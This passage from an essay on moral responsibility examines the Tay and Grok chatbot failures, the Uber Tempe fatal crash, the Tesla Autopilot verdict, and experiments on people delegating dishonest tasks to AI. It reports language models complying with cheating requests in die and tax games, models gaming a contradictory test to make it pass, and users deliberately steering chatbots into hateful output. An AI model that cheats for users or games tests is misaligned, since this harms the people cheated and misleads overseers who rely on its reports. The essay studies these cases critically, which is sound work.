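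Lee added that developers "cannot fully predict all possible human interactive misuses without learning from mistakes". Matthias said much the same about his lifts, and they are probably right. But Microsoft decided how many people would see the mistakes. It could have paid a few dozen people to try to corrupt Tay in private, or let Tay learn only from conversations that staff had checked. Both precautions seem reasonable for an experiment in entertainment, since the first would have meant paying some wages and perhaps waiting a few weeks, and the second would have slowed the learning.

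The computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2016), in *Bot authoring is not tool building*, thought that Microsoft "certainly should have known better", because the established state of the art was already better than Tay. Wolf, Miller and Grodzinsky (2017), in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, argue more generally that developers carry an additional burden of care when they release to the public software that changes through its interactions. This reverses step 5 of the argument about machines, because the unpredictability that was supposed to excuse the makers becomes a reason for them to take more precautions. Learning from users does explain at least part of what happened with Tay, but it does not excuse Microsoft, which chose to let Tay learn from strangers and advertised this with the tagline "The more you talk the smarter Tay gets".

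Microsoft did not really claim the excuse. On Thursday a spokesperson blamed "a coordinated effort by some users", but on Friday Lee apologised and wrote, "We take full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time." He accepted responsibility for the company's ignorance, and Aristotle thought people could be punished for ignorance that came from carelessness. Bryson gave Microsoft credit for this. She contrasted the company with Tony Veale, a maker of Twitter bots, who had insisted that anyone who held him responsible for them didn't understand agency.

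### What later chatbots learn from users

Developers now rarely let a chatbot learn from the public as Tay did. The model's weights stay fixed between updates, so a group of trolls cannot change it for everybody within hours. The company may train a later version on their conversations, but staff can filter the material and test that version before release.

Outsiders often can't tell how much companies train on conversations or how carefully they filter them. Stanford CRFM, a research centre that assesses what AI developers disclose, found in its *xAI Transparency Report* that xAI's privacy policy gives some information about this but does not directly meet the centre's standard for telling users.

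### Grok's old instructions

Developers also control a chatbot through its system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives along with the user's messages. A new system prompt can change the chatbot's behaviour at once, without any training.

xAI traced Grok's behaviour to such instructions, in a statement quoted at length in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July 2025, the company updated some code, and the update unexpectedly brought back a set of "deprecated" instructions, meaning old ones that programmers no longer intended to use. xAI blamed three passages. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering, and the last to reply "just like a human" and keep things engaging.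 According to xAI, these lines made Grok put an engaging reply ahead of its "core values" and reinforce any hate speech already in the thread.

If this is right, the same model behaved differently because its instructions had changed, not because it was learning in use. xAI identified the passages by ablation, which means removing parts of a system to see which ones make the difference. But the explanation may be incomplete. Engadget reports that some of the Nazi references were unprompted, and an instruction to match the tone of a post does not obviously explain those.

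This explanation also comes from xAI itself, and an accident is less embarrassing than a policy. heise online's *Anti-Semitic attacks by X-KI Grok* reports that Poland's digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, pointed out that Musk had explicitly asked for a chatbot that did not shy away from "politically incorrect" statements. The old instructions may have come back by mistake, or somebody may still have wanted that tone. Either way, people wrote the instructions and released the update. xAI described the mechanism in detail but did not say who approved the change or why tests failed to catch it. By contrast, Microsoft's Lee admitted the oversight but left the mechanism vague.

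xAI could have foreseen, without any theory of language models, that a chatbot that copies the tone of the posts around it might turn vicious when those posts are vicious. Nobody could have been expected to predict the name "MechaHitler", however. The Wall Street Journal's *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue* points out that small changes to a chatbot's instructions can have highly unpredictable results, and a company that knows this has a good reason to test every change.

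xAI had also had two warnings that year. In February an employee added an instruction to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) quotes an xAI engineer as saying that the company reverted it once people pointed it out, and that "the system is working as it should". Users could see the instructions, which is to xAI's credit, but it meant that the public was doing the checking after release. In May, by xAI's account, an employee got around the company's code review and modified Grok, which then made false claims about hate crimes against white South Africans in answer to questions on all sorts of subjects. xAI promised new safeguards. Two months later another change went wrong.

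Before releasing the update, xAI staff could have run the old and new versions on a few hundred existing threads, including some with extremist posts, and compared the replies. xAI ran similar experiments within days of the failure, so it evidently had the means. Testing beforehand might have delayed the update by a day.

The company could also have stopped Grok sooner. It said the update was live for 16 hours, which means until about 3 pm on 8 July, but staff had noticed the bad replies that morning. If both times are Pacific, Grok kept posting for at least three hours after they noticed. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites a report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. That may partly explain the delay, but the company is also responsible for the size of its safety team.

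xAI apologised, removed the old code, reorganised the system and published the new system prompt. A few days later it had to make another correction. Its new model, Grok 4, had no surname, so when users asked for one it searched the web, where it could find the viral "MechaHitler" meme. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes xAI's account of this, which adds that the company had changed the prompts again. Nobody had retrained the model on the abusive posts. They had simply become part of the web that it searched, so a chatbot with fixed weights could still pick up something from its predecessor's failure.

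### The people who provoked them

The users who set out to corrupt Tay meet the control and knowledge conditions more clearly than anyone at Microsoft. They chose the words, knew what the slogans meant and wanted Tay to post them. Other people, including some whom Tay insulted, then had to read the posts. The users are to blame for those insults, just as someone who taught a neighbour's parrot to abuse visitors would be to blame for what it said.

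Some of them might say that they were only exposing a flaw. That could be a good defence for someone who got Tay to say one awful thing and reported it to Microsoft, but it is hard to believe from people who coordinated to keep it going. Others might say that they typed only a line or two and that Tay's worst posts came from everyone's combined efforts. This excuse works better for someone who was idly curious than for someone who joined in to help the effort succeed. They also could not easily claim that they didn't know Tay would pick things up from them, since its tagline said so.

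Blaming these users does not make Microsoft less to blame, because blame is not a fixed amount to be divided between them. The company needed to guard against hostile users, much as the officers in the Dorset Yacht case needed to guard against the boys. A court that awards compensation, however, may have to decide how much each party pays.

With Grok, the users' role is less clear. The day after the posts, Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which suggests that users had manipulated it. Some probably had, but xAI later said that its own instructions had made Grok follow users' lead. People who deliberately coaxed Nazi slogans out of Grok deserve blame for that, but not people who asked an innocent question in a thread where others had posted hate speech, even if the reply was just as vile.

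### Regulators and courts

As of early December 2026, no regulator or court appears to have ruled on the July 2025 posts. On 9 July, the day after the posts appeared, Gawkowski asked the European Commission to investigate, according to Agence Europe's *Poland officially asks EU to use DSA to investigate anti-Semitic posts*. The DSA, or Digital Services Act, is an EU law that requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. In September the Commission sent X questions covering the antisemitic posts, IT-Online reports.

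The formal investigation began only on 26 January 2026, after a different scandal, in which users used Grok to turn photographs of real people, including children, into sexual images. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists the issues under investigation, including whether X properly assessed the risks of adding Grok to its platform. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok. Because X has a duty to look for risks in advance, the Commission can find it at fault without establishing that anyone could have predicted a particular post. The Commission had not reached a decision when Vergnolle wrote on 3 December.

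A French criminal investigation covers later posts by Grok. DW reports that in November 2025, four months after xAI's repairs, Grok wrote in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz had been for "disinfection". Prosecutors added Grok's Holocaust denial to an existing investigation of X and said they would analyse how the AI works, according to The Times of Israel's *French authorities probing Grok AI over ‘Holocaust-denying comments’*. Investigating judges took over in May 2026. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) reports that the prosecutor wants the judges to place Musk and his companies under formal investigation. Musk has called the original accusations politically motivated.

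The lawsuits over the sexual images bear most directly on how far a user's role reduces the company's responsibility. In July 2026 xAI sued a man it accuses of using Grok to make child sexual abuse material. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, points out that xAI was itself being sued in several courts over the same question. One of the people suing it is Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, who brought her case in London after users made sexualised images of her.

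The company, now called SpaceXSI, denies liability, partly because it "did not determine the content of the relevant users' prompts". Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026) also reports Asato's reply that the company admits rewriting users' requests to add graphic details. If so, the company was more than a bystander. Even if it had passed every request on unchanged, it would still have to explain why it built a system that carried them out.

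## The Uber crash in Tempe: what a human supervisor can answer for

A common proposal for keeping people responsible for machines is to have someone watch the machine and step in when it goes wrong. Miller proposes this for some autonomous weapons. A crash in Tempe, Arizona, tested the idea on 18 March 2018, when one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road. Rafaela Vasquez, a trained Uber employee, was sitting behind the wheel to prevent such a crash.

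The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency, investigates such crashes to help others prevent future ones. Its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the Tempe crash to fractions of a second.

### The last six seconds

It was just before 10 pm, on a dry street with lighting. The car was a Volvo to which Uber had added its own sensors and driving software, and it was travelling at about 44 mph. Its radar picked up Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away. The software then kept changing its classification of her:

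| Seconds before impact | Classification | What the software predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
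| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path, too late to steer around; holds off braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow down gradually |

These changes mattered because the software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it reclassified the object. Herzberg was walking across the road, but after each change the software treated her as a new object with no direction of travel. When a classification lasted a little longer, the software assumed that, as a vehicle or bicycle in the next lane, she would stay in that lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, its designers had not included crossing outside a crosswalk among the goals it could assign to pedestrians.

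Uber's engineers had also worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason, so they programmed a one-second delay for any situation in which only hard braking could prevent a collision. During that second, the software would check the hazard or the operator would take over. But the car didn't alert the operator when the delay began. The car travelled about 60 feet during the delay. The design then allowed hard braking only if it could still prevent the collision, not if it would just make the impact less severe, and by then it was too late to prevent it. Vasquez began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and she braked only after the impact.

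The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, but Uber switched this off whenever its software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes couldn't handle conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three, even though it would have started braking only 1.4 seconds before the original impact. The car could avoid her without stopping completely, because slowing down gave her time to get out of its way. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. However, when the British organisation Thatcham Research repeated the scenario on a test track with a dummy, a standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably.

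The car was not learning as it drove. All of Uber's test Volvos ran the same version of the software. Machine learning may help explain why the classifications kept changing, but people decided to discard the earlier positions, delay the braking and switch off Volvo's system.

### Where the operator was looking

Vasquez looked down towards the bottom of the centre console about six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before it. From the video, the NTSB calculated that she looked there for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. Her longest look, on the same stretch of road about 23 minutes earlier, lasted 26.5 seconds, in which a car travelling at 45 mph covers a third of a mile. In the last three minutes or so before the crash she looked down 23 times. Records from a video service showed that her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip.

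Even an attentive driver might not have seen Herzberg as soon as the radar detected her, because the car was coming out of a bend. But the NTSB estimated that such a driver would have had two to four seconds to see her and react in time to prevent the crash.

Vasquez told investigators that she had been using a tablet that Uber had installed for reporting unusual events, but the tablet's records contradicted this. According to Fox News, her lawyers later said she was looking at a messaging app for Uber staff while the show played. Newsday reports that they said the phone playing the show was on the passenger seat. If they were right, she was distracted by something to do with her job, which seems less blameworthy than watching television. The camera footage did not show what was at the bottom of the console, and because Vasquez eventually pleaded guilty, no jury had to decide whether she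 was watching the show or looking at the messaging app.

### The company and the state

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the car as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators as contributing factors, and attributed both to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk, possibly under the influence of methamphetamine, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The agency does not assign blame, so its finding of probable cause does not establish who was most at fault.

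Uber's self-driving division had no safety department, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was safety. Until autumn 2017 it had put two people in each car, one to watch the road and the other to record what the software did. It then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. Uber banned operators from using phones and filmed them. Supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and when they did, it was usually after someone had reported a possible violation. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 the company identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule, and dismissed nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked Vasquez's recordings before the crash.

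Uber therefore knew that some operators used their phones. It also knew that people cross roads where they shouldn't, because it used motorised dummies to train operators to watch for them. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote that "the sequence of events was predictable except for the exact time and place".

Arizona required very little of companies that tested self-driving cars. Under an order the governor issued 17 days before the crash, companies had to declare that a car met certain safety conditions only if they tested it with nobody inside. A test car with a person on board had to follow the same rules as any other car, so the state, like Uber, was relying on the person behind the wheel.

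### Why people stop watching

Vasquez had completed this route 73 times with the software in control. People who supervise a machine that is nearly always right tend to stop checking it, a problem known as automation complacency. The NTSB cites evidence of this from air traffic control, aviation accidents and simulated industrial plants. People are also worse at detecting failures when failures are rare, according to research the NTSB cites, so improving a machine can make its supervisor less reliable.

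An operator and a company can learn different things from the same machine. Suppose, for illustration, that an operator has to take over in an emergency on one trip in 1,000. An operator who has made 73 trips then has about a 93% chance of never having had to take over, so her experience suggests that looking away is safe. But Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, which at that rate would mean about 50 emergencies. If every operator looked down as often as Vasquez did, about 17 of those emergencies would begin while the operator was looking down. Most glances are short, so operators would still respond to many of these in time. Even so, the company is much better placed than any one operator to see that somebody will eventually miss one.

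An alarm can help when an operator's attention lapses, whereas telling operators to concentrate harder is unlikely to solve the problem. About 19 minutes before the crash, the software warned Vasquez that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. The alarm for the collision sounded only 0.2 seconds before impact. In Volvo's simulation, the car's original warning system would have sounded 2.5 seconds before. That might not have given her enough time to stop, but it would probably have made her look up sooner.

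When Uber resumed testing nine months later, it put a second operator back in the car and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. A new camera system sounded a chime if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also removed the one-second delay, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift and tested at no more than 25 mph. Some changes took engineering work, such as moving Uber's radars to another frequency. But adding a second operator required no new technology, since Uber had employed one in each car until a few months before the crash.

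### The nearest human

In March 2019 an Arizona county attorney announced that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment. A judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Newsday reports that her lawyer had argued that Uber should share the blame because it had sent her out without a second employee, which made a crash "not a question of if but when".

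A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to absorb the force and protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame when the system fails, even if they had little control over what happened, and so protect the technology's reputation. In Tempe, the police chief said soon after the crash that Uber was probably not at fault, and would not rule out charges against Vasquez.

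One of Elish's main examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot switched off and the pilots had to take control. One of them pulled the nose up when he needed to push it down. At the steepest angles, the computer treated the readings as invalid, which stopped the stall warning. The warning started again whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. Two of the three pilots had spent most of their careers in highly automated planes and had little practice flying by hand. American headlines still focused on the pilots' mistakes.

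Elish does not think this always happens. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians had no way to tell that anything was wrong, and investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer by the time the public heard about it. Elish also says she is writing about how the public perceives blame, not about legal liability.

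The obvious reply is that Vasquez had accepted a specific duty. She trained for three weeks, and Uber told her to watch the road, keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot just above the brake, and take over in an emergency. She could be fired for using a phone while operating a car. She also told investigators that she routinely met pedestrians crossing where they shouldn't. The Air France pilots were trying desperately to save the plane, while Vasquez, if the NTSB is right, was watching a television show. The show began streaming before the car reached a public road, so her attention did not simply drift. By the time she looked up it was too late, but we can trace her failure to a choice she controlled.

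I would be wrong, then, to describe her simply as someone with little control.

Vasquez could have prevented the death by doing what she had agreed to do. She had to keep her phone put away, which is easy, and stay alert for hours while nothing happened, which hardly anyone can do. If she had put the phone away but been daydreaming at the wrong moment, she would have deserved much less blame, and Herzberg might still have died. A company that relies on people to stay alert for that long has to plan for the times when they fail.

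Vasquez can therefore answer for not watching the road, but not for the missing second operator, the delayed braking or the disabled Volvo system, because she made none of those decisions. Convicting her was not scapegoating, but it is harder to accept that she alone had to answer in a criminal court. A prosecutor has to prove that a particular defendant committed a crime, and Uber's failures came from many decisions, most of which probably looked reasonable to the people who made them. Uber did answer financially, by settling privately with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks. The NTSB also got the company to explain its decisions in detail, although federal law bars the use of NTSB reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

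### A jury divides the fault

A civil jury can divide fault between a driver and a manufacturer. A Miami jury did so in *Benavides v. Tesla*, over a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, when he dropped his phone and bent down to get it. Electrek reports that the car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. According to Quimbee's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, Autopilot had detected the stop sign, the parked car and one of the two pedestrians.

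The victims' side argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and did too little to keep them attentive. Tesla blamed only McGee, who had overridden Autopilot's speed control by pressing the accelerator. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible (凤凰网科技, *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡*, 2026) and McGee 67%. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury ordered Tesla alone to pay another $200 million in punitive damages.

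The jury could hold both a careless driver and a careless company responsible, although fault can't be measured to the nearest percentage point and another jury might have said 25% or 40%. A jury applying the same approach in Tempe might well have given Uber a larger share than Tesla's, because Vasquez was an employee whom Uber trained, scheduled and filmed, while McGee was a customer. As her employer, Uber could ordinarily also have owed compensation for her share of the fault.

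McGee's car was not learning as it drove either. Tesla develops Autopilot's software centrally and sends it to cars as updates. In both crashes the sensors detected something ahead, the car failed to stop and the person behind the wheel was looking elsewhere. The weakness was in how the makers had designed the cars and how far they relied on people to supervise them. Unlike Matthias's lift manufacturer, they could not blame a machine that had changed its own rules while in use.

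Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to overturn the verdict or at least cap the punitive damages at three times the compensation. That cap would be about $129 million if the court counts only Tesla's share of the compensation. The appeal still appears to be pending in early December 2026.

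Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) opposes the award partly because the jury found the driver primarily responsible. This argument is weak by itself, because a company with a third of the fault may still have behaved badly enough to deserve punishment. The foundation's other argument, that Tesla did nothing reprehensible, is more relevant, and the court will have to judge it on the evidence.

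The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) and other business groups warn against making manufacturers fit safety features that are not standard in the industry. Their concern is reasonable, since a jury can always think of one more feature after a crash. But an industry could also avoid liability by agreeing to fit very few. The groups' argument would not have helped Uber, which had switched off emergency braking that came as standard on the Volvo.

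## Experiments on people who delegate a dishonest task to a machine

Rafaela Vasquez's job was to stop a machine from doing harm, and she gained nothing when it did harm. Someone who tells an AI agent to raise profits or cut a tax bill, by contrast, may gain if it cheats and may prefer not to know how it got the result. Experiments on delegation suggest that users sometimes find a machine's unpredictability convenient, whereas Step 5 of the argument about machines treats it as something that happens to makers and users.

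### Ten rolls of a die

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments. They involved more than 8,000 participants, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*. In the first two main studies, which had 597 and 801 American participants, each person watched ten die rolls on a screen and reported the results, earning one cent for each point reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60.

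Some participants reported the rolls themselves, while others did so through a machine. The researchers randomly assigned the way of instructing it:

| Way of reporting | What participants did | Share who were honest | Share if they had chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| In person | Entered each result | 95% | Almost none |
| Explicit rules | Said which number to report for each face of the die | About 75% | Almost none |
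| Example data | Chose one of three sets of past reports for the machine to imitate: honest, sometimes inflated or all sixes | About 50% | 33% |
| Broad goal | Set a seven-point dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% | 14% |

In the first study, participants in the machine conditions had to delegate. In the second, participants could choose whether to delegate, and those who did were about as dishonest as those who had to in the first.

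The last column, which was calculated for comparison and not measured, shows a weakness in the design. Köbis and colleagues counted every setting of the dial except "maximize accuracy" as cheating, so someone who set it without thinking had one chance in seven of looking honest. But carelessness can't explain all of the cheating. According to the institute, between a third and a half of those who cheated with the dial cheated as much as they could, which is at least 28% of everyone who used it and twice what random choice would produce. The main findings also held when the researchers compared the numbers reported instead of sorting people into categories. The dial probably did make people less honest, though the drop from 95% to 15% may overstate the effect.

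### Getting a lie without asking for one

Köbis and colleagues explain the results by supposing that people want the money but also want to think of themselves as honest. Participants can keep that self-image more easily by turning a dial towards profit than by writing a rule that tells the machine to report a six whenever the die shows a one, because with the dial they ask only for profit and don't have to spell out the lies the machine then tells.

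The program behind the dial did this literally, picking rolls at random and changing them until the total matched the setting. A participant who chose a middle setting could not have known which rolls the program would misreport. But the participant had read a description and watched an animation of how it worked, and so could foresee that it would misreport some. The program followed a few fixed rules and did not learn. If the explanation is right, the vagueness of the instruction weakened people's honesty, and a machine that does not learn can also accept a vague instruction.

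Deniability probably doesn't explain all of the drop in honesty. Honesty also fell by about 20 points with explicit rules, which leave people very little to deny, and the researchers had not expected this. They had predicted that more people would delegate when they could be vague, but about half did so whichever kind of machine they were offered. In a later study, participants wrote instructions in their own words, as vaguely as they liked. They said that only about a quarter of their instructions were requests to cheat, roughly the same share as with explicit rules, but independent raters put the share at 40%.

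Setting a dial may feel different to people from writing their own instructions, because somebody else has labelled one end "maximize profit" and presented that as a legitimate choice. Using it may feel more like accepting an offer than requesting a lie. If so, whoever designed the dial is partly responsible for how people use it. Köbis and colleagues mention a rental pricing tool that was marketed as "driving every possible opportunity to increase price" and led to accusations of unlawful price fixing. They recommend avoiding interfaces that make it easier for users to claim they didn't know how a machine would interpret their instructions.

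### When the agent can refuse

When someone delegates cheating to a person, that person may refuse, which acts as a check. In the study with written instructions, 390 people wrote one set for a human and one for a language model, and 975 others acted as the human agents. The agents earned less if they refused to report what the instructor wanted. They still complied with only 42% of requests for full cheating, compared with 93% for GPT-4, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development.

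Köbis and colleagues repeated this with a tax game, in which participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, knowing that 35% of what they declared would go to the Red Cross. Human agents followed 26% of the requests to declare nothing, while GPT-4 followed 61%. Most of the extra dishonesty came from this difference in compliance, since participants made nearly the same requests of humans and machines. On average, they intended a machine to declare 82.9% of their income and a human to declare 85.0%, and in the die game there was no clear difference.

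The researchers also tried six safeguards on four language models. They wrote a general reminder about honesty, a reminder that misreporting is dishonest, and an outright ban on misreporting, and placed each in the system prompt or at the end of the user's message. The ban at the end of the user's message worked best. In the die game, it was the only safeguard that stopped GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 from complying most of the time. The older GPT-4, however, became mostly honest with any of the six. Few people who want to cheat will add such a ban themselves. An employer's software could add it automatically, but someone would have to write a suitable ban for every task.

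Those models are now well out of date. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes an experiment with seven newer models on a programming task. The researchers told the models to follow a specification and also that the work would be accepted when all tests passed, but one test contradicted the specification. Five of the models cheated to pass it, in 88% of their runs. When the researchers added a sentence stating which requirement took priority, no model cheated in 280 runs. In 279 of them, the model left the test failing and reported the conflict.

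This does not replicate the die experiments, because no participant chose the vague wording and nobody stood to gain from it. But it suggests that vagueness can be easy to remove. A user who knows that one more sentence would probably prevent cheating, and leaves it out, can't blame the cheating on the machine's unpredictability.

### What a game for 25 cents leaves open

Participants in the die game could gain at most 25 cents by cheating. They could not lose a job over it or hurt anyone they knew, and only the research budget lost money. People instructing an agent to file their real tax return may well be more careful, because the authorities can punish them, but they may also be more tempted, because they have more to gain.

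Köbis and colleagues defend the method by citing research in which behaviour in die games predicted fare-dodging and deceptive sales practices. The tax game also had a more sympathetic victim. But participants in that game wrote instructions in their own words, so the evidence for the largest effect, the one with the dial, still comes only from die rolls. No independent replication of that effect appears to have been published by early December 2026. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) builds on the work with a mathematical model of people who choose moral or immoral AI agents, but the model assumes that delegating does not change how bad people feel about acting immorally, so it can't be used to test whether a vague goal makes cheating feel easier.

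Delegation can also improve people's behaviour. *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (2021) reports a game in which group members decide how much to contribute to a common account. Some participants chose one of five programs to play for them, including one that never contributed and one that always gave the maximum, and could not intervene afterwards. Delegation promoted cooperation, possibly because choosing a program commits people in advance, so they can't turn selfish halfway through. Whether a machine makes people behave worse probably depends on what they are asked to choose.

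### Whom observers blame

Deniability is more useful if other people accept it. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked people in Britain and the United States about an AI system that made money for its user by hacking bank accounts. When the user had ordered the hacking, participants rated the user's blame at 87 out of 100 and the AI's at 47. When the user had only told the AI to make money, the user's blame fell to 50 and the AI's rose to 74.

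Part of this reduction is fair. The user in the story was an ordinary person with an innocent goal, and someone with no reason to expect a crime deserves less blame than someone who orders one. But a dishonest user can type the same words, and an observer who sees only "make money" can't tell whether the user never thought of hacking or hoped for something like it.

Other changes in blame are harder to justify. Carro and Lagnado told a separate group that the AI consisted of two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. The user's blame fell from 50 to 28, though the user had done nothing different. When the researchers instead added a developer that had skipped its security tests, participants again judged the user less severely, but their view of the AI hardly changed. They held the developer about as causally responsible as the AI. So these participants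 did not reach the conclusion in step 6 that an autonomous machine leaves no one responsible.

*It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) tested whether people assign more responsibility to an AI that seems to have a mind. In one experiment, 101 people read about an AI that showed violent videos to a three-year-old. Half of them were also told that the AI was called Tony, could make intentional decisions and liked playing the guitar. On average, this group assigned 10.2% of the responsibility to the AI and 23.2% to the company, compared with 5.8% and 29.5% in the other group.

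The evidence that a company can escape blame by giving its software a personality is weak. The responsibility had to add up to 100%, so any increase in Tony's share had to lower someone else's. Joo also used one-sided tests, which count only differences in the expected direction, and both results were only just significant. In another of Joo's experiments, 163 people rated each party separately on a scale from 1 to 7, so they could rate the AI higher without rating the company lower. A name and hobbies raised the AI's rating from 2.4 to 3.0. The company's rating also rose, from 5.6 to 6.0, though this could easily be chance.

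People can also blame a machine without believing it has a mind. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy found that people divided responsibility between a driver and an AI-powered warning system, but not between a driver and a mechanical one, although they regarded both as mere tools. In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), the most important factor was whether participants thought it possible to blame a machine at all.

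### When the machine cannot take its share

Courts cannot make an AI system pay, so any fault jurors would assign to it has to be assigned to another party. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) had 199 Americans act as jurors in cases such as an AI deleting a business's data. Each juror judged two cases, dividing the fault in each among the victim, the user, the company that ran the AI and the AI itself. About 36% assigned some fault to the AI in at least one case. Jurors who thought everyday AI systems had more of a mind were only slightly more likely to do so (correlations of 0.11 and 0.12).

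The researchers then told the jurors that the AI could not bear fault and asked them to divide the fault again. Three jurors had started with the same division: 10% for the victim, 40% for the company, 35% for the user and 15% for the AI. One of them moved the AI's whole share to the company. Another increased everyone else's share in proportion, giving the victim 12%, the company 47% and the user 41%. The third raised the victim's share to 25% and the user's to 45%, and lowered the company's to 30%. If the loss were $100,000 and the court deducted the victim's share, the third juror's new division would cost the victim an extra $15,000.

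In 73% of the 97 divisions that had given the AI some fault, at least part of its share shifted to the user or the victim. Much of this shift was only the proportional increase that the second juror made. After allowing for that increase, the figure was 27%.

These numbers describe what people do, not what they ought to do. Nguyen and colleagues present a case for assigning the AI's whole share of the fault to the company, partly because an employer has to answer for an employee's share. That seems right when the AI went wrong by itself, but not when it did what a dishonest user wanted, since the user should then bear at least some of that share. There is no good reason to move any of it to the victim, because the jurors had already counted whatever the victim did wrong, and the victim did nothing more between the two rounds.

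*Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias* (Dong and Bocian, 2023) reports three experiments with 1,259 participants, in which people assigned responsibility to an AI for their own wrongdoing but not for other people's. When users blame the machine, we should consider how much they have to gain from believing it is responsible.

### Choosing not to know

Suppose a landlord tells an AI agent to get the highest rents it can. He suspects it will lie to tenants about competing offers, so he turns off the reports that would show him its messages. He can truthfully say that he did not know what it told anyone and could not have predicted it, but he avoided finding out because he had a good idea of what he would find.

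The legal term for this is wilful blindness. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025), which applies the doctrine to companies, says it requires a high probability that something is true and a deliberate step to avoid confirming it. Merely failing to ask is negligence. In one of the paper's examples, a manager tells the compliance team not to run any new checks until the next audit, and the company turns out to have processed illegal payments. A developer that cancels a safety test for fear of the result is in much the same position, and can't use its ignorance of what the test would have found as an excuse.

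Even Zimmerman and Rosen, who excuse most ignorance, could blame the landlord if he knew it was wrong to turn off the reports. The participants who turned the dial to "maximize profit" have an even weaker excuse. The dial let them avoid saying what they wanted, but they had seen how the machine worked, so they were hardly ignorant.

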